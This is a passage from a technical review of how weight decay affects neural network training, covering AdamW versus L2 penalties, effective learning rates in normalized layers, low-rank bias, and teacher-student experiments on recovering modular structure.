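Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v). At each step it changes the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, so weights with large and small gradients change by similar amounts. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient, so Adam divides the penalty by √v as well. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.001, and the weights' gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01. The penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times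 as fast. AdamW leaves the decay out of both averages and subtracts ηλw directly, so both weights shrink by 0.001η per step.

The difference is greatest for a connection that has no effect on the loss, which is the kind a penalty should remove according to the connection-cost argument. With an L2 penalty, the gradient for that weight is just λw, and Adam divides it by its own recent size, which largely cancels λ. The weight starts moving towards zero at about η per step and follows practically the same path whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. Under AdamW, the weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ at each step, so a larger λ shrinks it faster.

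Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, found that the ratio of average gradient to weight varied by roughly two orders of magnitude across the weights of a translation model, so an L2 penalty with a λ that suited some weights would overwhelm the gradients of others. When they kept separate running averages for the penalty, Adam did as well as with decoupled decay on translation and Atari games. A carefully tuned L2 penalty could also match AdamW, and they concluded that decoupling mainly makes tuning easier. Still, a good λ for one optimizer is a poor predictor of a good λ for another, and studies of grokking, in which networks generalize long after memorizing their training data, report different best settings for stochastic gradient descent and AdamW.

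### Which solutions AdamW favours

Adam's steps rarely move a weight by much more than the learning rate η, while weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks it by ηλ|w| per step. The two balance when |w| is 1/λ, so a weight can't stay far above that size. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turn this into a theorem for full-batch training. They prove that if AdamW converges, the limit satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The theorem requires that the learning rate never rises, that its sum over all steps grows without limit, and that Adam's running average of the gradient has no longer a memory than its running average of the squared gradient.

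Within those limits, the theorem does not favor small weights. In Zhao's example, where every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, λ = 0.1 allows weights up to 10, so (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2) all qualify. At λ = 3 the limit on the largest weight is 1/3, which forces the two weights to be equal, because the only perfect fit left is (1/3, 1/3).

A tight limit on weight size can favour mixed networks over unmixed ones that would otherwise tie with them. In the network that copies a and b, the unmixed solution needs weights of 1, while the fully mixed solution, at 45 degrees, needs weights of size 0.71. With λ = 1.25 the limit is 0.8, so the fully mixed network still copies both inputs perfectly, but the unmixed one can reproduce only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of each. At the more usual λ = 0.1, both networks fit easily within the limit.

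Xie and Li tested the limit on a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, with λ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within about 1/λ with three settings of the optimizer's running averages, but not with the common default, which averages squared gradients over many more steps. They also think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are very noisy.

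Noise creates a different problem for the connection-cost argument. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyse weights whose gradients are pure noise. Adam scales the noise up to full-sized steps, which add about η² to a weight's average square each time, while decay removes 2ηλw². The two balance at

w² = η/(2λ)

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 0.1, the typical weight is 0.07. So an unneeded connection with a noisy gradient doesn't shrink to zero under AdamW, and raising λ a hundredfold only reduces its typical size to a tenth. Lowering the learning rate, as most training runs do towards the end, also reduces it, but with a delay. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the weights of Pythia-70M, a small language model, lagged behind a changing value proportional to √(η/λ). Early in training,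 though, the learning signal accounted for most of the weights' growth, so the pure-noise analysis doesn't describe every phase.

### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Many networks normalize a layer's output by rescaling it to a standard spread. Batch normalization, for example, subtracts a unit's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling all the unit's incoming weights doubles both its activity and the standard deviation, so only the direction of the weight vector affects the normalized output.

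In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out that a penalty on squared weights can't restrict what a batch-normalized layer computes, because shrinking all the layer's weights by the same factor leaves its output unchanged. Yet weight decay raised the test accuracy of a batch-normalized image classifier, ResNet32, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

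The reason is that decay controls how far each step turns the weight vector. Since the vector's length has no effect on the loss, the gradient is always at right angles to the vector. Let r be the vector's length and s the length of the gradient step. By Pythagoras' theorem, the step raises the squared length from r² to r² + s². Without decay, the vector keeps growing and each step turns it less. Decay removes about 2ηλr² per step, so the length settles when

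s² = 2ηλr², or s/r = √(2ηλ)

For small steps, s/r is the angle in radians by which the weight vector turns at each step, so it is a natural measure of the effective learning rate. At equilibrium it does not depend on the size of the gradient or the initial length of the vector. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.001, the weights turn by 0.08 degrees per step. Raising λ a hundredfold, to 0.1, increases the effective rate tenfold, to 0.8 degrees per step. Raising η a hundredfold instead would have the same effect.

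Kosson and colleagues derive the same square-root law for stochastic gradient descent with momentum and for AdamW, with constants that depend on the momentum. The predicted angles closely matched their measurements in the normalized layers of an image classifier and a GPT-2 language model. With an L2 penalty inside Adam, the angle also depends on the size of the gradient. In one image classifier trained this way, some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others, whereas AdamW turned all the layers at similar speeds. Kosson and colleagues suspect that this balance is AdamW's main advantage.

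*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) gives the characteristic time for reaching equilibrium under AdamW as 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, this is 5,000 steps for λ = 0.1 but 500,000 for λ = 0.001. In a run of 50,000 steps, a network with the larger λ spends most of its training at equilibrium, while one with the smaller λ does not reach it, and its turning speed still depends on its initial weights. An experiment comparing the two therefore varies the learning-rate schedule as well as the amount of decay.

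### Replacing decay with a learning-rate schedule

If decay works through the effective learning rate, a network should be able to get the benefits of decay without using it. Zhang and colleagues trained a batch-normalized network without decay, but after every epoch (one pass through the training data) they rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had in a run with decay. This rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs, yet it closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay. Adding decay to the last layer, which had no normalization, closed the rest. Bjorck and colleagues used the same technique to explain why decay in the first 50 epochs alone works about as well as decay throughout. In their account, early decay keeps the weights small for the rest of training, which keeps the effective learning rate high.

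Zhang and colleagues' other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. In networks without batch normalization, decay under K-FAC acts roughly like a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. In one image classifier, decay reduced a measure of this sensitivity from 498 to 51 under K-FAC and from 564 to 142 under stochastic gradient descent. In networks with batch normalization, decay keeps the weights small, which prevents a stabilizing term in K-FAC from dominating the curvature estimates. None of the three mechanisms involves a preference for fewer connections.

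In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the argument to networks whose outputs do depend on the size of their weights. They trained image classifiers with different initial learning rates and then lowered the rate to the same small value. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and sum of squared weights but different test errors. Their penalized losses were therefore equal and couldn't explain which run generalized best. When the researchers varied both η and λ, the best results had roughly the same product ηλ.

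They argue that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from falling to zero. The gradients of individual batches then stay noisy, and the noise pushes training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. If they are right, explicit decay works by strengthening an implicit regularization. The experiments support this account, but the link between noise and lower sensitivity is still a conjecture.

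D'Angelo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models with 124 million weights and found that λ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. They then trained a model without decay, adjusting η at each step so that η divided by the length of the weight vector matched its value in the run with decay. The entire loss curve then matched as well. This worked only with full-precision numbers, because training without decay diverged in the lower-precision bfloat16 format.

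*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the test much more precise by comparing pairs of runs with very different learning rates and weight sizes but the same ratio of the two at every step. In 26 comparisons, covering several architectures, datasets and optimizers, the median difference in loss was 0.0025, and all were below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of these setups shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. A run with no weight decay also reproduced the loss curve of a run with λ = 0.1, to within 0.005 on average, when the two had the same effective learning rate.

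The match is approximate, and normalization alone doesn't explain it. In one model, removing the normalization of the attention layers' queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Freezing the trainable scaling factors in the remaining normalization steps raised it to 0.018, even though this made the network less sensitive to the size of its weights. Rapid swings in the learning rate also weakened the match.

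These experiments suggest that research on modularity could supplement a simple sweep over λ with a control run that has no weight decay but matches the effective learning rate of the run with decay. If both runs develop the same groups of units, the effective learning rate explains the groups better than a preference for small weights does. The comparison would have to use the weights themselves, since networks that differ by a rotation of the hidden units can have identical losses.

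A model with lower loss before fine-tuning can perform worse after it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to four billion weights with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. For a model trained on 140 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, λ = 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but λ = 0.3 gave the best results afterwards. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the best tested value after fine-tuning was λ = 1, ten times the usual default.

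Han and colleagues link this adaptability partly to representations in which a weighted sum of units can separate categories. This property is weaker than disentanglement, since even the network that stores a + b and a − b has it.

### Lower rank

The clearest structural effect of weight decay is to lower the rank of weight matrices, which is the number of nonzero singular values. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) prove that in a deep linear network with one output, an L2 penalty leaves every hidden weight matrix with rank one when gradient descent converges. Such a network needs to compute only one weighted sum of its inputs, so the lower rank doesn't discard anything useful.

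For a class of nonlinear networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove a bound that forces the stable rank of the weight matrices, on average, closer to its minimum of 1 as λ grows. They define stable rank as the square root of the sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.41, while one with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.05.

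Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten units on 1,000 random inputs. Stable rank fell as λ rose, even when the networks misclassified many of their training examples, so a fall in rank doesn't show that a network has found the structure of its task. They also found low stable ranks in pretrained language models such as Phi-2 and GPT-J, but that result doesn't compare different amounts of decay.

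Weight decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, as Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) explain in *Spectral Weight Decay*, so it doesn't lower the rank by itself. For example, a 10 per cent reduction turns singular values of 3 and 1 into 2.7 and 0.9, and their ratio stays at 3. Decay and the loss together push the matrices towards low rank, especially where the network multiplies two matrices directly, because an L2 penalty on both is then equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers are such a pair.

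Andriianov and colleagues instead subtract roughly the same amount from every singular value of each matrix. In a language model with 257 million weights, this more than halved a measure of effective rank compared with no decay, but raised the validation loss by 1.1 per cent. In a model with 500 million weights, if they allowed the loss to rise by 4 per cent, they could compress the weights 1.89-fold after using their method but only 1.14-fold after ordinary decay, which had evidently left much more of the rank in place.

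The difference should be largest in normalized layers. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) shows that ordinary weight decay changes only the length of these layers' weights, so it has no useful effect once the gradient of the loss has vanished. Nuclear-norm decay can still change their direction, and in preliminary experiments on modular addition it rapidly lowered the rank of the query and key matrices.

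### Why low rank is not separation

One experiment seems to connect low rank with modules. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained two networks on different tasks and added their weight matrices together. With enough weight decay, the combined network did nearly as well on each task as the network trained for it, provided the two tasks' inputs were perpendicular to each other. Gradient steps add only multiples of the training inputs to each unit's first-layer weights. Once decay has erased the initial weights, only combinations of the network's own training inputs remain, so its first layer hardly responds to the other task's inputs.

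But the experimenters created this separation by choosing perpendicular inputs and training the networks separately. When the inputs overlapped and the labels followed different rules, the combined network did badly. Adding the matrices also puts both tasks on the same hidden units, although the tasks use different input directions.

A layer's rank is a poor measure of whether its units form separate groups. Suppose a layer has four inputs and four hidden units. If each input connects only to its own hidden unit, the layer is perfectly separated, but its rank is 4, the highest possible. If all sixteen weights are equal and nonzero, the rank is 1, and every unit receives the same mixture of all inputs.

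Now let the first two inputs connect equally to hidden units 1 and 2, and the last two to units 3 and 4. The rank is 2, and the wiring splits into two groups. If we rotate units 1 and 3 together by 45 degrees, and do the same with units 2 and 4, every unit connects to every input, but the rank is still 2.

| Layer | Rank | Best connectivity score Q |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit per input | 4 | 0.75 |
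| All weights equal | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate groups | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two groups after rotation | 2 | 0 |

Rank is the number of independent quantities a layer passes on. An experimenter can compare it with the number of factors in the data, since a linear layer that must preserve four independent factors needs a rank of at least four. But rotating the hidden units doesn't change the rank, so an experimenter can't tell from the rank whether each factor has its own unit or is spread across all of them.

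## Experiments with known modules: can a student network recover its teacher's parts?

Teacher-student experiments directly test whether a trained network recovers a known structure. The experimenter builds a teacher network from chosen modules, then trains a randomly initialized student network to match its outputs. The experimenter can then compare the student's weights with the teacher's.

### A teacher that adds up modules

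Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, used a linear hypernetwork as the teacher. A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network. This one stores M modules, Θ₁ to Θ_M, each of which is a complete table of first-layer weights. A task is a list of M numbers, the task code z, and most of the numbers are zero. For each task, the teacher adds up the modules in the proportions that the code gives:

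W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

It then applies W(z) to the input, passes the result through ReLU units and combines their activities using output weights that are the same for every task. With six modules and the code (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0), for example, the first-layer weights are 0.6Θ₁ + 0.7Θ₂.

Every module here has a weight for every first-layer connection, and all the modules use the same hidden units. The modules are therefore not separate groups of units, so a connectivity score such as Q couldn't detect them.

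The student has the same design but doesn't receive the task codes, so it has to learn both its own modules and a code for each task. For every task in a batch, 300 steps of gradient descent fit the code to examples while the modules stay fixed. One more step then updates the modules and the output weights. To test the trained student, the experimenters give it a task with a new combination of modules and fit only the code. If the error stays high, the student's modules can't be combined to perform that task.

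### Which combinations the student has to see

Schug and colleagues identify two conditions on the training tasks. Compositional support means that every module appears in at least one task. Connected support means that the tasks cannot be divided into two groups with no modules in common.

In one example, the teacher has six modules. The training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Every module appears, but no task combines any of the first three modules with any of the last three. A student can fit all these tasks perfectly and still fail on a task that combines modules 1 and 6.

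Combining modules from different groups fails because hidden units have no fixed order. The student might use its first hidden unit for the job of the teacher's first unit in modules 1 to 3, but use its second hidden unit for that job in modules 4 to 6. Each arrangement works within its own group, but adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights that correspond to different teacher units. A fifth kind of training task, which combines modules 3 and 4, forces the student to use the same order in all six modules.

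Schug and colleagues prove that, when both conditions hold, a student with zero loss on the training tasks also has zero loss on every other task code, including combinations it has never seen. The proof also assumes that the student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, that the inputs cover the whole input space, and that some technical conditions hold. Three randomly drawn codes are enough for each pair of modules, so 15 tasks are enough for the five pairs in the example.

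### Recovery up to a mixture

A second theorem shows that such a student's modules are linear mixtures of the teacher's, apart from the order, sign and scale of the hidden units. For example, the student might store Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂, and could then build the first layer 0.6Θ₁ + 0.7Θ₂ with the code (0.65, −0.05).

Weight decay doesn't remove this mixing, because the student can rotate its modules and codes together without changing the sum of squared weights, just as a linear network can rotate its hidden units. (Schug and colleagues cite work by Lachapelle and others in which an L1 penalty did separate the factors of a related problem.)

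Their measure of recovery, the module alignment score, therefore ignores mixing. They first fit a linear map from the teacher's task codes to the student's, and use it to rewrite the student's modules in the teacher's terms. Let Tᵢ be the list of all the weights into the teacher's hidden unit i, across all modules, and Sⱼ the rewritten list for the student's hidden unit j. The score is

alignment = minᵢ maxⱼ |cos(Tᵢ, Sⱼ)|

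where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Each teacher unit gets its best match among the student's units, and the score is the worst of these best matches. If a teacher had three hidden units with best matches of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.70, the score would be 0.70.

A score of 1 means full recovery up to a linear map. In the experiments below, each list has 96 weights, and random weights would score only about 0.3 even with 512 student units to choose from. Student units that match nothing don't lower the score, so a student can score well even if it has many of them.

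### Spare capacity and the weight decay sweep

In the experiments that test the theory, the teacher had six modules, 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and four outputs. Some students trained on discrete tasks, which add the chosen modules in equal proportions and are therefore finite in number. Others trained on continuous tasks, in which the proportions vary. For both kinds of task, alignment was high when the support was connected, but noticeably lower when it was disconnected, even though the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷ in every run.

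Schug and colleagues then gave the student more capacity than the teacher. A little extra capacity helped, because a student of exactly the teacher's size is hard to train to a low enough loss. But on discrete tasks, alignment fell noticeably and error on new combinations rose once the student had more than 8 times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules (128 units and 12 modules).

A student with spare modules can fit its training tasks without learning the parts they share. For example, if there are ten discrete training tasks and the student has at least ten modules, it can store each task's finished first-layer weights in a separate module and fit every task perfectly.

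In principle, weight decay should discourage storing each task separately. Suppose the teacher's six modules are orthogonal and the squared weights of each add up to 1. Each task sums two modules, both multiplied by 0.71, so the squared weights of its first layer also add up to 1. The student's squared weights then total 10 if it stores ten tasks separately, but 6 if it stores the six shared modules. A squared-weight penalty therefore favours the shared modules, as long as the student can't shrink its modules and enlarge its codes to compensate.

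Schug and colleagues tested this on discrete tasks, using students with 16 or 32 times the teacher's modules and hidden units. They trained the modules with AdamW at four strengths of weight decay and averaged the alignment over five runs:

| Weight decay λ | 96 modules, 256 units | 96 modules, 512 units | 192 modules, 256 units | 192 modules, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
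| 0.00001 | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
| 0.0001 | 0.770 | 0.675 | 0.848 | 0.804 |
| 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

The strongest decay changed the alignment by less than 0.02 compared with no decay, and only the first column rises steadily. Schug and colleagues conclude that adjusting weight decay can't repair the damage. (Oddly, the students with 192 modules did better than those with 96, so the harm from spare modules doesn't simply grow with their number.)

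However, even the strongest decay in this sweep was very weak. The learning rate η, which scales AdamW's decay, fell from 0.001 to almost zero over 60,000 steps, averaging about 0.0005. At λ = 0.001, a weight with zero gradient would lose only about 3 per cent of its size over the whole run. At the more common λ = 0.1, it would lose about 95 per cent. The sweep is good evidence that a small amount of decay doesn't help, but it doesn't show what a large amount would do.

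### Why continuous tasks are easier

Spare capacity did no apparent harm when the tasks were continuous. This may be partly because there are infinitely many such tasks, so no student can keep a module for each one.

But a student could still fit the training tasks by learning separate modules for each pair of teacher modules. In the six-module example, two student modules are enough to build every task that combines modules 1 and 2, and another two are enough for modules 2 and 3. Ten modules would cover all five pairs, with a separate order of hidden units for each pair, and the student would again fail on new combinations. A student with 12 modules has enough for this solution, and the training loss doesn't rule it out. Schug and colleagues infer that the learning dynamics favour the shared solution. That would be implicit regularization, though they don't identify its source.

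Discrete tasks are not always a problem either. Schug and colleagues also trained hypernetworks to act in a small maze, where each goal combined one of five mazes, five target objects, two actions and four locations. Although there are only 200 such goals, performance on unseen goals stayed fairly stable as the student grew. In a second maze environment, with continuous preferences for objects of different colours, extra capacity also did no harm, at least up to the sizes that the available memory allowed.

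### A harder version with limited data

The theory assumes unlimited data for each task. In a more realistic experiment, Schug and colleagues used a teacher whose modules set the weights of several layers, and gave the student only a few hundred examples per task. They held out a quarter of the module combinations for testing. With eight modules and at most two per task, a linear hypernetwork reached 87 per cent accuracy on the held-out combinations, and a nonlinear one reached 96 per cent. Two standard methods without modules, ANIL and MAML, reached about 60 per cent.

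When each training task used a single module, so nothing connected the modules, both hypernetworks scored about 27 per cent on held-out tasks, worse than ANIL (56 per cent) and MAML (47 per cent).

Even the successful students had trouble with larger combinations of modules. The nonlinear hypernetwork trained on at most two modules at a time scored 78 per cent on tasks with four modules and 33 per cent with eight. Taking more steps to fit the code seemed to help somewhat, so the modules themselves may not be the main problem.

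Weight decay may have played a larger part here. A search over training settings tried only two values of λ, and the best results came with 0.01 for both hypernetworks and 0.0001 for ANIL and MAML. The search also varied the learning rates and another setting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decay. It selected for low error on new combinations and didn't measure alignment.

### Large networks without built-in modules

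Spare capacity looks much more useful in a later study from an overlapping group. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks, without a hypernetwork or modules, on tasks from a similar teacher. The networks received a description of the task along with each input. Given enough training tasks, larger networks did better on unseen combinations, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

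In one set of experiments, the teacher had 16 modules and used up to three at a time, giving 696 possible combinations. The network's predictions on held-out tasks were almost perfect (R² of 1.00 to two decimals) when it received the task code itself, a rotated version of the code, or a sentence naming the modules. When it had to infer the task from examples, R² was still 0.97.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an ordinary ReLU network can imitate such a teacher to any fixed accuracy using a number of units proportional to the number of modules. Memorizing every combination would take exponentially many units. A compact solution therefore exists, but whether gradient descent reliably finds it is an open question.

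The two studies are compatible because they used different tasks and different tests of success. In Redhardt and colleagues' study, each active entry of the task code could take any of six values from 0.5 to 1.0, so the same modules appeared in many different proportions, as in the continuous tasks where Schug and colleagues had no trouble. Most of Redhardt and colleagues' networks also received the task code in some form, whereas Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks always had to infer it.

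Redhardt and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of hidden activities could recover the task code, but didn't compare the network's weights with the teacher's modules. The weighted sum recovered the code with an R² between 0.90 and 0.99 for the networks with 16 modules, and across many networks this score closely tracked performance on new combinations. But a network whose hidden units mix the parts can pass the same test, so a large network can handle new combinations well without keeping the teacher's parts separate.

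The choice of training tasks mattered in both studies. Redhardt and colleagues extend the requirement of connected support to any kind of student, since two different teachers can produce identical training data when the support is disconnected. In their experiments, performance fell when the training tasks left out a module, split the modules into two isolated groups or included some modules only rarely. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that vision models' performance on new combinations of concepts depended more on the diversity of the data than on its quantity. Training on more of the possible combinations led to representations in which each concept adds its own component.

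Redhardt and colleagues used AdamW with a small amount of weight decay, chosen in an initial search from three values between 0.0003 and 0.003. They included no run without decay, so their results can't show whether it contributed.

### Modular networks that miss the modules

Giving the student a modular architecture doesn't guarantee that its modules will match the task. Boopathy and colleagues studied targets that are sums of several functions, each depending on just one weighted sum of the inputs. Their student had the same form. Each module passed one weighted sum of the inputs to a small network, and the student added up the results.

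In one theoretical model, the number of examples that an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while a suitable modular network avoids this growth. But in experiments on sums of sine waves, a modular network trained from random initial weights needed more examples than the ordinary network did. Its modules also matched the true input directions less closely than those of a modular network with better starting weights.

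Boopathy and colleagues found those better starting weights by adjusting each module's input direction before training to minimize the sum of squared weights needed to fit the data along that direction. The idea is that fitting the data along a wrong direction takes large weights. For example, suppose the target depends only on x₁, and the two training points are (0, 0) with target 0 and (1, 0.1) with target 1. A function of x₁ needs a slope of 1 to fit both points, but a function of x₂ needs a slope of 10, and the squares of these slopes are 1 and 100.

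After this search, they trained all the weights in the usual way. On a nonlinear version of the sine task, the test loss was 0.39, compared with 0.56 for a modular network with random initial weights and 1.30 for an ordinary network. They also joined six small photographs into one input and trained the networks to classify all six. On combinations of classes absent from training, accuracy was 49.9 per cent with the search, 45.3 per cent for the modular network without it and 42.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

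Without the search, gradient descent found some of the structure in the photographs. The example module that Boopathy and colleagues show became sensitive mostly to one of the six pictures. With the search, the module responded to a single picture even before training on the task. So a small weight norm can help identify the right modules, but ordinary training from random weights may not find them. The experiments don't vary weight decay, so they can't show whether adding it would have let ordinary training match the search.

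### When the penalty's best solution is out of reach

One theoretical reason for doubt comes from Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), who study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an L2 penalty in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*. They divide the possible weights into regions so that, within a region, each hidden unit is active on a fixed set of training examples. They call the loss landscape favourable if almost every region contains a solution with the lowest possible penalized loss and no inferior local minimum, meaning a point with higher loss that small changes to the weights can't improve.

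With n training examples and d inputs, they prove that the landscape is favourable if there are at least on the order of 2ⁿ or nᵈ hidden units, whichever is smaller. For 20 examples with ten inputs, that is about a million units. Earlier work had shown that, without a penalty, on the order of n/d units, or about two in this case, are enough to make regions with inferior minima rare. The penalty makes the problem harder because many networks fit the data but very few do so with the smallest possible weights.

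Boursier and colleagues prove that such large widths are necessary when the inputs are perpendicular to each other. With 1,000 hidden units and 40 examples with non-zero targets, gradient descent (in the limit of tiny steps) has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the best penalized solution, for any λ up to a limit that depends on the data. In experiments with targets from a teacher with ten hidden units, very few regions contained a best solution until the student's width passed a similar threshold.

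The solution with the lowest penalized loss can differ from the teacher, so failing to find it isn't always bad. In another theorem, a single teacher neuron produces all the targets, yet the network with the lowest penalized loss uses more than one direction. The simplest version of the data has three examples with three inputs each: (1, 0, 0), (8/9, −4/9, 1/9) and (8/9, 4/9, 1/9). The teacher's neuron has incoming weights (0.8, 0, 0.6).

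The L2 penalty again measures each balanced ReLU unit by the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, which is 1 for the teacher's neuron. If its incoming weights are shortened to (0.8, 0, 0.444), the neuron still fits the first example but gives slightly too little on the other two. Two small extra units, each active on only one of those examples, can make up the difference. The main unit then contributes 0.915 and the extra units 0.038 each, for a total of 0.991. With a small enough λ, the penalty therefore favors three units over the one that generated the data.

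Boursier and colleagues prove that very small initial weights, with a correspondingly small λ, can instead lead to the simpler answer, a network that computes the same function as a single neuron close to the teacher's. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Early in training, while the weights are still tiny, all the active units turn towards the same direction, and the penalty is too weak to separate them later.

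In their experiments with five inputs, 100 hidden units and λ = 0.00001, the effective rank of the hidden weights dropped within 1,000 epochs when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, it stayed at its maximum long after the network had fitted the data, and fell only after about ten million epochs. In this setting, the size of the initial weights matters more than the penalty for recovering the teacher's structure.

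### Weight decay and shared neurons

Another kind of toy model has known features instead of known modules. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study a small network that must compress many features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. The researchers control the amount of sharing with weight decay. With strong decay, the network represents mainly the most frequent features, with little overlap. With weak decay, or with a rule that makes the weights grow, it represents many more features, which overlap.

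A simple calculation shows why decay has this effect. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction p of the examples, with a mean square of 1 when it appears, and ignore its overlap with other features. The network uses the same weights to encode and decode the feature, so it returns the feature scaled by s, the sum of those squared weights. With half the squared error as the loss and an L2 penalty, the total is (p/2)(1 − s)² + (λ/2)s. This is smallest at s = 1 − λ/(2p), or at zero if that number is negative. At λ = 0.02, the network returns a feature that appears in 10 per cent of examples at 0.9 of its strength and loses one that appears in 1 per cent.

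More weight decay thus reduces sharing by dropping rare features, much as a larger λ removed the weaker factors from the linear network that had to output 3a and b. The remaining features may not each have their own neuron, because the L2 penalty is again the same for every rotation of the compressed layer.

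## Experiments with noise and initial weights: implicit regularization

Weight decay didn't reliably recover the modules in any of the experiments where they were known. Adding noise inside the network works better in some conditions. Qian and colleagues added noise to a network's hidden units while it learned a task with four separate parts. The idea came from earlier work on networks of logic gates, which evolved towards modular designs when random errors flipped their bits.

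### A task with four separate parts

The network receives four independent numbers, each between −2 and 2, and must apply a different random nonlinear function to each one. It has three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units each. The units are leaky ReLUs, which keep positive values and multiply negative values by 0.1. A fully modular solution has four separate pathways, but far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later.

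During training, each hidden unit's activity h receives random noise with variance σ²|h|^α. With α = 0, the noise is additive and equally strong in every unit. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to the activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes the firing of real neurons. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the activity. At σ = 0.1, a unit with an activity of 4 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases.

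To count modules, Qian and colleagues take the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights and rescale them to length 1. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of two units is the sum of the products of these rescaled weights. It is 1 if the units draw on the same sources in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no source in common. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of S. The matrix

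L = I − D⁻¹S

is a version of the graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged) reveal the groups. Multiplying by D⁻¹S replaces each unit's value with an average over similar units. If a group shares no sources with the rest, a vector with 1 for its members and 0 for all other units stays the same under this averaging, so L turns it into zero. Each separate group therefore adds one eigenvalue of zero.

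Suppose units 1 and 2 receive only the first input, and units 3 and 4 only the second. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gap after the second one indicates two groups. If a few cross-connections raise the similarity between the pairs to 0.1, the second eigenvalue becomes 0.18 and the gap shrinks to 0.82. If all four units use both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which indicates a single group. For the task with four functions, a large gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues indicates success.

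In the first layer, this gap also tests structural recovery, because four groups that share none of the four inputs must have one input each. A smaller gap is harder to interpret. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna, 2021) describes two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. Their functions stayed entangled with even a moderate number of links between them, and separated only when the links were extremely sparse.

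Qian and colleagues' network formed four groups with Poisson-like or multiplicative noise. With additive noise or no noise, it mixed its inputs and showed no clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue.

### The penalty that each kind of noise implies

The difference follows from how noise in a hidden unit reaches the output. If unit j receives noise εⱼ and has weight wₖⱼ to output k, that output shifts by the sum of wₖⱼεⱼ over all the hidden units. The noise in different units is independent, so products of two units' noise average to zero. The expected squared error therefore rises by

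σ² Σₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

With α = 0, the expression no longer depends on the activity and reduces to σ² times the sum of squared weights, so additive noise acts as an L2 penalty on the noisy units' outgoing weights. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, noise with σ = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.02.

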